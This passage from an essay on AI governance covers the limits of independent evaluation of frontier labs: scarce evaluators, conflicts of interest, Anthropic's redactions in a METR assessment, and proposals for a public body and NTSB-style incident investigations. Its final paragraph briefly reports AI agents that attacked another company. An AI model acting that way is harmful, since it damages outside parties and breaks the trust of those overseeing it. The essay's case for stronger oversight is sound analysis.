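Qualified people are harder to find. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is right about the whole company, but six people can test a few important claims. Assigning evaluators at random would also achieve little at first, because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and few other teams could replace it. Developers may also hire the experts or buy their companies. Mowshowitz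 cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Evaluators who hope for such an offer have a reason to be lenient, so independence rules should require them to wait before joining a company they have examined.

Secrecy is the most serious objection. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared internal data and let staff give interviews, but it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that publishing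 the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too and so increase the danger.

That argument may well be correct, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't weigh it without seeing what the company removed. A public body could judge disputed redactions in safety reports, just as European authorities and courts decide how much a credit agency must disclose when it claims trade secrecy. The body would need secure premises and expert staff, but it wouldn't have to repeat the evaluation.

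Serious incidents may justify compulsory access for investigators. A reader commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong calls for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Legislators could require this for incidents above a set level of severity. Under such a law, OpenAI could not have limited the investigators to seven questions and a few weeks of events, and they could have asked how its training produced agents that attacked another company.
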